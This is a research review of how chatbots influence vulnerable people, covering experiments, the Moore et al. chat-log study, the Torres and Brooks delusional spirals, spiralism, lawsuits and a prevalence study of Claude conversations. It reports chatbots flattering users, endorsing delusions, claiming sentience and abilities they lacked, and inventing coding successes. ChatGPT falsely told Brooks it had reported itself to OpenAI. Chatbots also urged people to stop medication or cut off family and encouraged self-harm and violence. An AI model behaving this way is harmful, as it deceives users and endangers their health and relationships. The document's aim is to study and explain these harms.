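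Distressed or unconfident people aren't necessarily easier to persuade. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire explained that people have to take in a message and then yield to it, and low confidence may make them readier to yield but worse at following the argument. A 1992 meta-analysis by Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood fits this account. People with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with high or low self-esteem, while less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent people. A chatbot might change the balance between these effects, since it can rephrase a point until the user understands it.

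### Children and adolescents

Young children seem to defer to machines more than adults do. In 2018 Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues repeated Asch's line-judging test with small robots in place of the actors. Adults resisted the robots' wrong answers. Children aged 7 to 9 got 87% of the lines right alone but 75% alongside the robots, and about three quarters of their mistakes matched the robots' answers.

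The evidence on adolescents concerns trust and closeness more than belief. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, to read two chatbot conversations about a pupil whose classmates had ignored their ideas. The chatbots gave similar advice, but one said it cared and would always be there to listen, while the other explained that AI doesn't have feelings. Among those who expressed a view, 67% of the adolescents preferred the warm chatbot and 14% the plainer one, compared with 53% and 29% of parents. The adolescents felt closer to the warm chatbot (3.6 against 2.8 out of 5) but didn't find it reliably more helpful.

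Adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the plain one. The gaps were roughly half a standard deviation. The two groups showed no detectable difference in depression, but parents rated it and may have missed some. It is only a guess that the adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot would also believe more of what it told them.

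Younger participants trusted the warm chatbot slightly more. The Reporter for Kids also mentions research in which 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to trust AI companions, and those with mental health difficulties showed more signs of dependence. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) calls the evidence on this age group uneven and warns that findings from adults don't automatically carry over. EducationHQ describes a project that may provide better data, though it covers digital life in general. Researchers are recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners and will follow them for 18 months.

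### Older adults

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues gave 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 two well-known moral puzzles. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a switch that sends it towards one person instead. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. Participants judged whether the sacrifice was appropriate, watched a recording of ChatGPT arguing the opposite, and judged again.

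| Changed sides | Aged 19–28 | Aged 65–83 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch puzzle | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge puzzle | 32% | 41% |

The overall difference between the age groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the older group's ratings also moved significantly further on the switch puzzle, even though older participants had been more confident in their first answers. Among the older participants, those who changed sides on the footbridge puzzle scored lower on nearly every cognitive test, but there was no such pattern on the switch puzzle.

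This is the most direct evidence that a potentially vulnerable group is influenced more, but it is suggestive at best. Only 12% of the older group had used a chatbot like ChatGPT before, compared with 84% of the students, so novelty may account for some of the difference. Everyone saw a counterargument, so some people may have changed their answers simply because they had to think again. The sample was also too small. The researchers estimated that it could reliably detect only odds ratios of about 3.5 or more, and the ratio on the switch puzzle was about 2.1. None of the participants reported a history of dementia.

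### A month with ChatGPT

The fullest evidence on dependence comes from two linked studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises the trial and adds data from ordinary users.

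The trial recruited 2,539 adults, of whom 981 finished. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions: text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional one. They also assigned people to personal topics (such as a treasured memory), practical topics (such as budgeting), or no set topic, making nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning signs of compulsion.

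By the end of the trial, participants were on average less lonely but socialised less. Since every group used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. The table gives the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Contact with people | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More time on the chatbot | Higher | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Voice instead of text, for equal use | Lower | No clear difference | Lower | Lower |
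| Personal instead of open topics, for equal use | Higher | No clear difference | Lower | Lower |

Most participants used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes, but a few used it far more. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time, the heaviest users' social contact fell significantly, and their dependence and problematic use rose significantly. Loneliness rose less clearly across the tenths, although heavier users ended the month lonelier in the main statistical analysis. The advantages of voice also shrank with longer use. Heavy users of the distant voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text.

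The researchers randomised the version and the topic, but participants chose how long to chat, so the first row of the table is only a correlation. Heavy use might have crowded out friends, or people whose social lives were already shrinking might have chatted more. How sociable people were at the start barely predicted how much they used the chatbot (a correlation of −0.09), which is weak evidence against the second explanation. But a break-up in week two, for example, could still have caused both the heavier use and the drop in social contact. Time on the chatbot also accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much people's social contact changed.

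Participants who scored high on dependence and problematic use early in the trial improved more with the engaging voice than with text, which suggests that vulnerable people don't always fare worse. High scores tend to fall when people retake a questionnaire, but that should have happened equally in both groups. However, the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so even the early dependence scores came after some exposure.

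Phang and colleagues also used software to search more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations for emotional signals, such as affection or requests for support. Among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature, most signals were rare or absent for most people. They appeared regularly in the top tenth of users and, for a few, in more than half of their conversations. Most of these users changed little over three months, but small groups became either more or less emotional in their chats. Neither study set out to recruit vulnerable users, and neither measured users' beliefs.

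### Loneliness

Loneliness and chatbot use may increase each other. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found some evidence in both directions. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, measured by a single question. Chatbot use did not significantly predict scores on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Folk and Dunn urge caution because, as PsyPost reports, their analyses were exploratory.

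Other surveys are similarly mixed. PsyPost describes research in six European countries that linked social chatbots to psychological distress in all six and to loneliness in four. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that neuroticism, social network size and problematic use predicted loneliness, but the amount of use did not directly predict it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other people. The researchers adjusted for the 63% they did not reach again, but they could not be sure how those people were doing.

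Short randomised trials of chatting with AI show little harm or benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes another, in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

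This evidence is about whether lonely people come to rely on chatbots. It doesn't show that they change their minds more than other people do after hearing the same argument.

### Attachment, trust and knowledge of AI

In exploratory analyses, Fang and colleagues found that participants with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended the month lonelier, and that those who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it. In the 21-day trial, people who wanted social connection saw the companion as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it affected their dealings with other people more.

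Trust is a much poorer predictor of persuasion. Neither trust in AI nor experience of using it predicted who changed sides in the trolley study. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, where a chatbot covertly promoted bad purchases, people who trusted AI more made somewhat more harmful choices, but the association was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues trusted a supposed AI less but were just as affected by its flattery. People may be able to distrust a source and still find its argument convincing, and trust probably matters more for whether they return to it.

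Knowing about AI also protects people less than they might expect. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people play the part of a language model in training. The lesson raised their scores on a questionnaire about AI and made them harder to persuade, but the scores did not predict who resisted persuasion. The lesson may have taught a habit of scrutiny that such questionnaires do not measure.

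### Illness, disability and bereavement

Sabour and colleagues found that participants with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful purchase (p = 0.03). This is some evidence of a larger shift in that group, but the researchers examined many traits, and one result of this strength could easily occur by chance. All the participants had also reported being well, so the finding is weak evidence about people with clinical depression. Depressed people also might not be easier to influence in every direction. Self-verification theory suggests that someone who thinks badly of herself would readily accept criticism and resist praise.

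People prone to psychosis may be unusually easy or unusually hard to convince, depending on the claim. In 1988 S. F. Huq, Philippa Garety and David Hemsley had people draw beads from a hidden jar until they were sure which of two jars it was. People with delusions asked for fewer beads than other participants did, so an agreeable chatbot might convince them sooner. But delusions by definition resist contrary evidence, so the same person might dismiss a chatbot that disagreed. An average susceptibility score for this group could be misleadingly normal, because the two tendencies could cancel out. With mania, the worry is more about consequences, because someone who feels invincible may act on a new idea the same night.

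The best evidence on intellectual disability comes from research on police interviews. Isabel Clare and Gisli Gudjonsson reported in 1993 that adults with mild intellectual disabilities yielded to leading questions more often than adults of average ability, and were more likely to answer yes regardless of the question. The "police chatbot" that multiplied false memories in healthy volunteers also used leading questions. It is reasonable to expect a larger effect in people with intellectual disabilities, but the evidence for this comes from interviews by humans, not chatbots.

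The argument that people who are bereaved or in acute crisis are vulnerable is mostly about their circumstances. Someone in Ruth's position might weigh arguments as well as ever and still be harmed more by accepting a bad one.

### When people are easier to influence

The same person may be more easily influenced at some times than at others, and sleep loss is the clearest example. In an experiment published in 2016, Steven Frenda and colleagues asked people to sign a false statement that they had pressed a forbidden key on a computer. After the first request, 50% of those who had stayed awake all night signed, compared with 18% of those who had slept. The study didn't involve chatbots, and someone using one at 3 a.m. hasn't necessarily missed a night's sleep, but a chatbot is one of the few sources of advice available at that hour.

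Longer conversations don't necessarily persuade more. In the conspiracy trials, a single tailored message had most of the effect of a full dialogue, and in the quiz experiment people grew warier of Claude with each question. Sabour and colleagues found weak evidence of the opposite in their emotional scenarios, where participants were more likely to move to a harmful option in later scenarios than in earlier ones (p = 0.06). The scenarios concerned separate problems, so participants may have been getting used to taking the chatbot's advice.

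On the ChatGPT platform, most emotional signals appeared 3 to 10 times as often in spoken conversations as in typed ones. But in a trial that randomly assigned people to voice or text, researchers found no clear sign that voice made users more emotional. The difference on the platform is probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak.

The effect of memory is harder to judge because Phang and colleagues left it on for everyone in the trial. They write that they would vary such personalisation if they ran the study again.

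Having nobody to check with may matter most, judging by the effect of a single dissenter in Asch's experiments. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most had told no one, according to The Washington Times (2026), so their friends had no chance to question the advice.

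### Studying the people whom experiments exclude

Researchers who test manipulation have good reason to exclude people it might badly hurt. Most claims about vulnerable users are therefore extrapolated from people selected for not being vulnerable. If every participant is well, a study may find no link between illness and persuasion even when severe illness strongly affects how easily people are persuaded.

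Even a trial that admitted everyone would need to be very large to detect whether some groups are more easily influenced than others. Suppose it had just enough people to detect a chatbot's average effect. Comparing the effect in two equal halves of the sample, such as lonely and not lonely participants, doubles the margin of error, because each half gives a noisier estimate and the comparison combines the noise of both. If the difference between the halves is half the size of the average effect, the trial needs 16 times as many people to detect it. It needs even more if only one participant in twenty is vulnerable. Null results from a study of 130 or 233 people are therefore weak evidence that vulnerable users are no more easily influenced than others.

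Researchers have several ways around the exclusion problem, each with a different blind spot.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients, played by a language model | How a chatbot treats someone who writes as if ill | Whether a real patient would believe the reply |
| Benign targets, where the chatbot promotes a harmless or helpful belief | Whether some groups move further, with random assignment | Whether the same holds for frightening or shameful beliefs |
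| Observational logs | What happened over months to people no trial would admit | Whether the chatbot caused it |

Simulated patients let a tester try dangerous conversations thousands of times without hurting anyone, but they are poor stand-ins for real people. In DeepMind's experiments, a model told to manipulate did so about twice as often with simulated users as with real ones. *Train Yourself as an LLM* also cautions that tests in which one AI persuades another don't directly reflect how susceptible people are.

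Benign targets are the most promising of the three because they let researchers randomly assign real patients. Trials of therapy chatbots already do this with distressed teenagers and adults, and pooled results generally show small to moderate improvements in symptoms, though these are not always statistically significant. But the trials usually measure whether patients feel better, and seldom whether they changed their minds more than healthy people would have. A third of the adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study had a mental health diagnosis, which shows that a study with a harmless task needn't exclude such people.

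A trial could use the same honest chatbot to correct a common misconception about sleep or medicines in patients and healthy volunteers, and give a control group from each population a leaflet instead. If the chatbot changed patients' beliefs more than volunteers', relative to the leaflet, that would be direct evidence that patients are more easily influenced. It would also mean that an honest chatbot could help them more.

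## What do the records of harmed users show?

In the chat logs of people who say a chatbot harmed them, chatbots often praised users' ideas as momentous, claimed to have feelings and endorsed impossible beliefs. The logs are the closest available view of how a delusional spiral unfolds in real life. They are much weaker evidence that chatbots cause these spirals, because people volunteered the logs as examples of harm and the main study has no comparison group.

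### Nineteen users, 391,562 messages

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chats of 19 people. Some answered a survey about harm from chatbots, some came through a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others. Each person exchanged between 125 and 121,415 messages with chatbots, and the person with the most messages sent and received them over 583 days. Where the logs included the model's name, it was usually GPT-4o.

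One of the 19 users died by suicide. Nine developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine had long discussions about AI sentience. Six used rituals, such as a special greeting to check that the chatbot was still the same being. One user began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might do. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read every message, along with the three before it, and scored how well each code fitted. To check its work, the researchers coded 560 messages without seeing Gemini's answers, with three people judging each one. Gemini agreed with the majority 78% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini's agreement with the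 majority was 0.57, and the human coders' agreement with one another was 0.61.

Most of Gemini's errors were labels it should not have applied. People rejected 116 of the 299 labels it had applied and found only 8 that it had missed. Its reliability also varied greatly from code to code.

| What the message did | Average share of messages | Labels that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praised or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
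| Chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot claimed an ability it lacked | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claimed or implied sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorsed a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

(The shares are averages across users, so the lightest user counts as much as the heaviest.)

The figure for grand significance is therefore unreliable. If only 4 in 13 of those labels were right, the true share would be about 12%. Thirteen messages are too few to correct the figure properly, and the human coders often disagreed about this code. The figure for sentience is much more reliable, although the code is broad and covers "I love you" as well as outright claims to be conscious.

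### What came before the longest conversations

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. Conversations also continued longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, apparently by more than 50%. Expressions of romantic interest and claims of sentience tended to appear together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot's odds of doing so within three messages were 7.4 times the baseline, and its odds of claiming sentience were 3.9 times the baseline.

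Such messages may keep people talking, as the replies to users' goodbyes did on companion apps. But people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to turn it romantic. The analysis didn't compare each user's romantic conversations with that user's other conversations, so a few people with both romances and very long chats could account for much of the pattern.

The paper gives two figures for how many users expressed romantic interest, 19 in one passage and 15 in another. Both may be right, because its table counts only the 15 users with at least five such messages, and the other four may have written fewer.

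### Replies to people in crisis

Two of the researchers read every user message that Gemini had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed that users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 of them and thoughts of hurting someone else in 82.

After the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%. In about 10% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. After the violent messages, it encouraged violence in 33.3% of cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, but the introduction and the chart give a third, so the 17% is probably the discouragement figure repeated by mistake.

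These percentages describe very few people. Only three users wrote five or more of the suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more of the violent ones. The researchers also checked only a sample of the replies by hand. In that sample, people confirmed 3 of the 10 replies that Gemini had labelled as encouraging violence, and 3 of 10 for self-harm, so the true rates could be well below a third and a tenth. Some of the replies were still plainly dangerous. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wished to, take revenge.

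### Eugene Torres

Message counts can't show how a belief develops. The most detailed public records that do are those of two men whose spirals both took place in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update notorious for flattering users.

The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025) describes Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan who began using ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. The next year, soon after a difficult breakup, he brought up the theory that the world is a computer simulation. ChatGPT asked whether he had ever felt reality "glitch". He said not really, but that he sensed something was wrong with the world. ChatGPT's replies grew longer and more rapturous, and soon it was telling him that he was one of the "Breakers", souls sent into false systems to wake them from within.

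Over the following week he chatted for up to 16 hours a day, while still going to work. On ChatGPT's instructions he gave up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medicine, took more ketamine, and cut ties with friends and family. ChatGPT also told him that he could fly if he believed it completely enough. About five days in, he saw a message advising him to get mental help, but the message then disappeared. ChatGPT said this was "the Pattern's hand".

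Torres grew suspicious when ChatGPT's ideas for raising $20 to renew his subscription failed. He demanded the truth, and ChatGPT replied that it had set out to break him and had done the same to 12 other people. It added that he was the first to survive and should expose the deception. Torres also believed this supposed confession, which replaced one false story with another in which he was just as important. When the article appeared in June, he was still using ChatGPT. He thought that it was sentient and that he had to stop OpenAI from removing its morality.

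Gruber (2025), a technology writer, objects that Torres raised the simulation idea himself and, given his prescriptions, was probably not entirely well beforehand. Torres and his mother said he had no history of illness that might cause a break with reality. Both accounts could be true, since a breakup and anxiety can leave someone vulnerable without making him psychotic. Although Torres raised the topic, ChatGPT turned a general theory about the universe into a claim about him.

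### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter near Toronto, had used ChatGPT for years for recipes and for advice during his divorce. On 6 May he watched a video about pi with his youngest son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The New York Times analysed the three weeks of conversation that followed, and DT Next reprinted the article as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

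Brooks remarked that mathematicians seemed to be taking a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, said this was where mostly accurate explanation began to give way to flattery. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that ChatGPT told Brooks he had "pierced the veil" only 36 messages after his first question about pi. Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy." He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all.

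ChatGPT then claimed that Brooks's theory could break the encryption that protects banks and governments, and told him to warn the authorities. When its real code made little progress, it reported successes that hadn't happened. Brooks contacted the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and a number of cryptographers. Almost nobody replied, and ChatGPT told him this was because his findings were so serious. It also told him that a security agency was probably watching him, and he began looking through his curtains before he went out.

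By this time Brooks was chatting for more than ten hours a day and barely eating. His brother told him to snap out of it. ChatGPT responded sympathetically to Brooks, listed reasons why he wasn't having delusions of grandeur, and offered to write a toned-down version of the story for his brother. Brooks began to play the matter down. His friends were worried about him but also excited, and his best friend admitted feeling a little jealous.

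Brooks had already asked Google's Gemini a leading question, and it had told him he would be a modern Einstein if the theory worked. On 24 May he asked again in neutral terms, and Gemini put the chance that the theory was true at "approaching 0%". He spent half an hour pasting each chatbot's answers into the other until he could no longer believe ChatGPT. ChatGPT apologised and claimed to have reported itself to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full chats. Adler knew that ChatGPT could not report itself, and OpenAI confirmed this. He also ran OpenAI's safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. They rated 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattering Brooks for being unique.

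The New York Times also gave excerpts of the chat to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both continued much as ChatGPT had, whichever part of the chat the excerpt came from. The excerpts were short, with fewer than 20 messages each, but the result suggests that the preceding conversation mattered more than the brand of chatbot. Gemini identified the problem when Brooks described the theory from scratch.

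Experts disagree about whether Brooks was ill. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan read hundreds of pages of the chat and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She also thought his cannabis use was significant. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional, but did not meet him until July, after the episode was over.

### What recurs

Chatbots told Torres that he was a soul sent to wake a false world, and Brooks that he was a self-taught genius. In the 19 logs, every user received at least five messages labelled as ascribing grand significance. Chatbots less often claimed a unique bond, telling users in 7.7% of messages that they understood or supported them as nobody else did, although 17 of the 19 users received at least five such messages.

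In the clearest examples of dismissed counter-evidence, ChatGPT blamed the vanished warning on "the Pattern" and treated the experts' silence as confirmation. The logs add little evidence of such dismissals. Gemini applied this code to 2.7% of chatbot messages, but in the sample that people checked, a majority of coders never found an example.

Withdrawal varies the most of the four. Torres cut himself off from nearly everyone outside work. Brooks still saw his children and talked to his friends, but he stopped being open with the one person who had told him he was deluded. Both men lost contact with people who disagreed with them, which can happen even to someone who still has many friends around.

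Outside checks also seem to matter for recovery. Milton describes Joe Alary, another member of the support group, who spent five months and more than $25,000 on an AI companion that he believed would lead to a unified theory of physics. He stopped believing after programmers he had hired looked at his files and found nothing of value. Torres asked the chatbot for the truth and stayed deluded. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the simulated spirals, in which the chatbot was users' only source.

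All these patterns come from users chosen because they had been harmed. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the selection guaranteed that all 19 users had them. Some of the 19 had appeared in the press, and Brooks helped the researchers find participants, so the study and the news stories are not fully independent evidence. People who still believe their delusions are probably missing, because they wouldn't describe themselves as harmed.

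Praise and summaries of the user's messages are also common in harmless conversations. To learn which of the 28 behaviours are unusual, researchers would have to count them in the logs of equally heavy users who were not harmed. They could also compare each person's messages before and after the false belief appeared, since several of the logs cover more than two years.

The logs give some indication of who was vulnerable. According to Gemini's labels, 15 of the 19 users mentioned a mental health condition of their own, diagnosed or not, in at least five messages. When people checked 10 of these labels, they confirmed only 6, so the real number may be lower. It is also unclear whether 15 is high, because there was no comparison group and people often talk to chatbots about their mental health.

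### Spiralism

Most delusions are private, but in 2025 some users came to share one. They posted very similar texts, many written by GPT-4o, about spirals, recursion, resonance and awakening. Adele Lopez described the phenomenon that September in an essay on the forum LessWrong, and it became known as "spiralism". Its adherents generally believe that their chatbot is a conscious being they helped awaken, and that they and the chatbot should help others do the same. They exchange prompts, sometimes called seeds, that bring out a similar character when someone else pastes them into a chatbot.

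Spiralism has no founder or scripture. Its followers most likely share a doctrine because many people had the same kind of conversation with the same few models, then copied the results into one another's chats. Models can also drift towards these themes without a believer prompting them. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that when two copies of Claude talked freely to each other, they usually ended up discussing consciousness and spiritual unity.

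The 19 logs contain much of the same vocabulary. Gemini labelled 42% of chatbot messages as having metaphysical themes such as awakening or recursion, and human reviewers confirmed 13 of the 14 labels they checked. One user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, pasted it into new conversations and kept refining it. A seed works the same way, except that people pass it to each other.

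Unlike Torres, spiralists have fellow believers, so both the chatbot and other people can reinforce the doctrine. But online posts don't show how many of their writers are sincere rather than playing a game, or how many are harmed.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother's lawsuit alleged that the company had marketed a dangerous and untested product. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court did not decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

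Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at age 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family and helped him prepare. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, and that he had misused the product. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and do harm in another. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

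Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic. OpenAI has called his experience "incredibly heartbreaking", and a member of its support staff had earlier written to him that the episode showed "a critical failure in the safeguards".

His case is now part of a larger proceeding. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In October Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits, which it expects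 to join the coordinated cases. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide. In another, the group says ChatGPT exploited a woman's longing to communicate with a loved one who had died.

Courts have issued a few other orders. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a California judge temporarily required OpenAI to keep a man's account locked. His former girlfriend had alleged that ChatGPT fuelled his delusions about her and helped him harass her. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop a lawsuit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. The suit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. No court decided in these orders whether a chatbot had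 caused anyone's delusions or death.

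## How common is the harm, and how much of it do chatbots cause?

In a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have tens of thousands that carry this risk. How much illness chatbots cause is much less certain. Medical records suggest that they worsen existing psychosis more often than they start it in healthy people, but no study has yet shown how these patients would have fared without a chatbot.

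### One week of conversations

The 19 users in the chat-log study had come forward because a chatbot had harmed them, so their logs can't show how common such conversations are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a random sample of Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Anthropic staff led the work, so the company was studying its own product. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for three kinds of distortion, each on a scale from none to severe.

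| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Example of actualised distortion | Share actualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information | The user confronts an imagined conspirator | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | The user regrets adopting its verdict | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | The user sends a message it drafted, then writes "it wasn't me" | 0.018% |

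"Potential" means that the conversation could distort what the user believes, values or does. If Claude told Ruth that her sister was certainly after the insurance money, the conversation would have reality distortion potential. The distortion would be actualised if Ruth accepted this false claim and changed her will. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential to distort values and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

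The ratings for values and actions depend mainly on how much the user delegates to Claude. Ruth could get a high rating for asking it to write every message to her sister, even if each one said exactly what she meant.

The researchers looked for actual reality distortion in conversations with moderate potential for it as well as severe, so dividing the 0.048% rate of actual distortion by the 0.076% rate of severe potential doesn't give the share of severe cases that became actual distortion. They grouped about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential into themes. If those were all the conversations at these two levels, roughly one in ten showed signs that the user had taken on a false belief.

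Sharma and colleagues think the actualised figures are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. But the software could also have counted too many cases. The most common subject of reality distortion was what other people think and feel, and the software had only the user's account of them. If Ruth's sister really is after the money, for example, the software could have mistaken a true belief for a distortion.

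The validation was also fairly loose for such rare events. More than 95% of the software's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one level. If the software wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the reported figure. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

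### Where the risk was highest

The subject of the conversation made a large difference. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for some 40% of use. (The 8% includes moderate ratings and all three kinds of distortion, so it isn't comparable with the 0.076%.)

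Claude more often distorted reality by validating what users already believed than by inventing things. Most themes of reality distortion escalated during the conversation, as the feedback-loop theories predict, but distortion of values and actions usually stayed at the same level.

About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Distortion potential was generally more common when users were more vulnerable or more attached to the chatbot. Among conversations with that potential, the share that showed actual distortion also generally rose with vulnerability or attachment. That share was most strongly associated with attachment and with treating the chatbot as an authority.

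This is some of the most direct evidence that vulnerable people are harmed more in everyday use. But the same model rated both vulnerability and distortion from the same transcript, so a single message about being followed by the neighbours could have raised both ratings. Distressed people probably also talk more about relationships and health, where distortion is more common anyway.

### Approval and the upward trend

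In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and a user who never discovers such a mistake has no reason to withdraw approval. Approval was well below average when the software found that the user's values or actions had actually been distorted, partly because it often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret.

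Anthropic's own training signal favoured distorting replies less than users' ratings did. The researchers had a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite distortion. The model didn't strongly favour the distorting replies, but it didn't reliably avoid them either.

Conversations rated as having moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May, but the increase continued over several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. Users also discussed high-risk subjects more often, but the rate rose within those subjects too.

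People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, users may have submitted fewer ratings about them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. The trend could then appear even if ordinary use had not changed.

### From conversations to people

At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user, though these may include some of the 76,000. The same arithmetic gives 48,000 conversations in which users show signs of having taken on a false belief. These figures count conversations rather than people, and someone in a delusional spiral may start several a day. The rates could be quite different for other chatbots, such as companion apps, which have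 far more conversations about relationships and far fewer about code.

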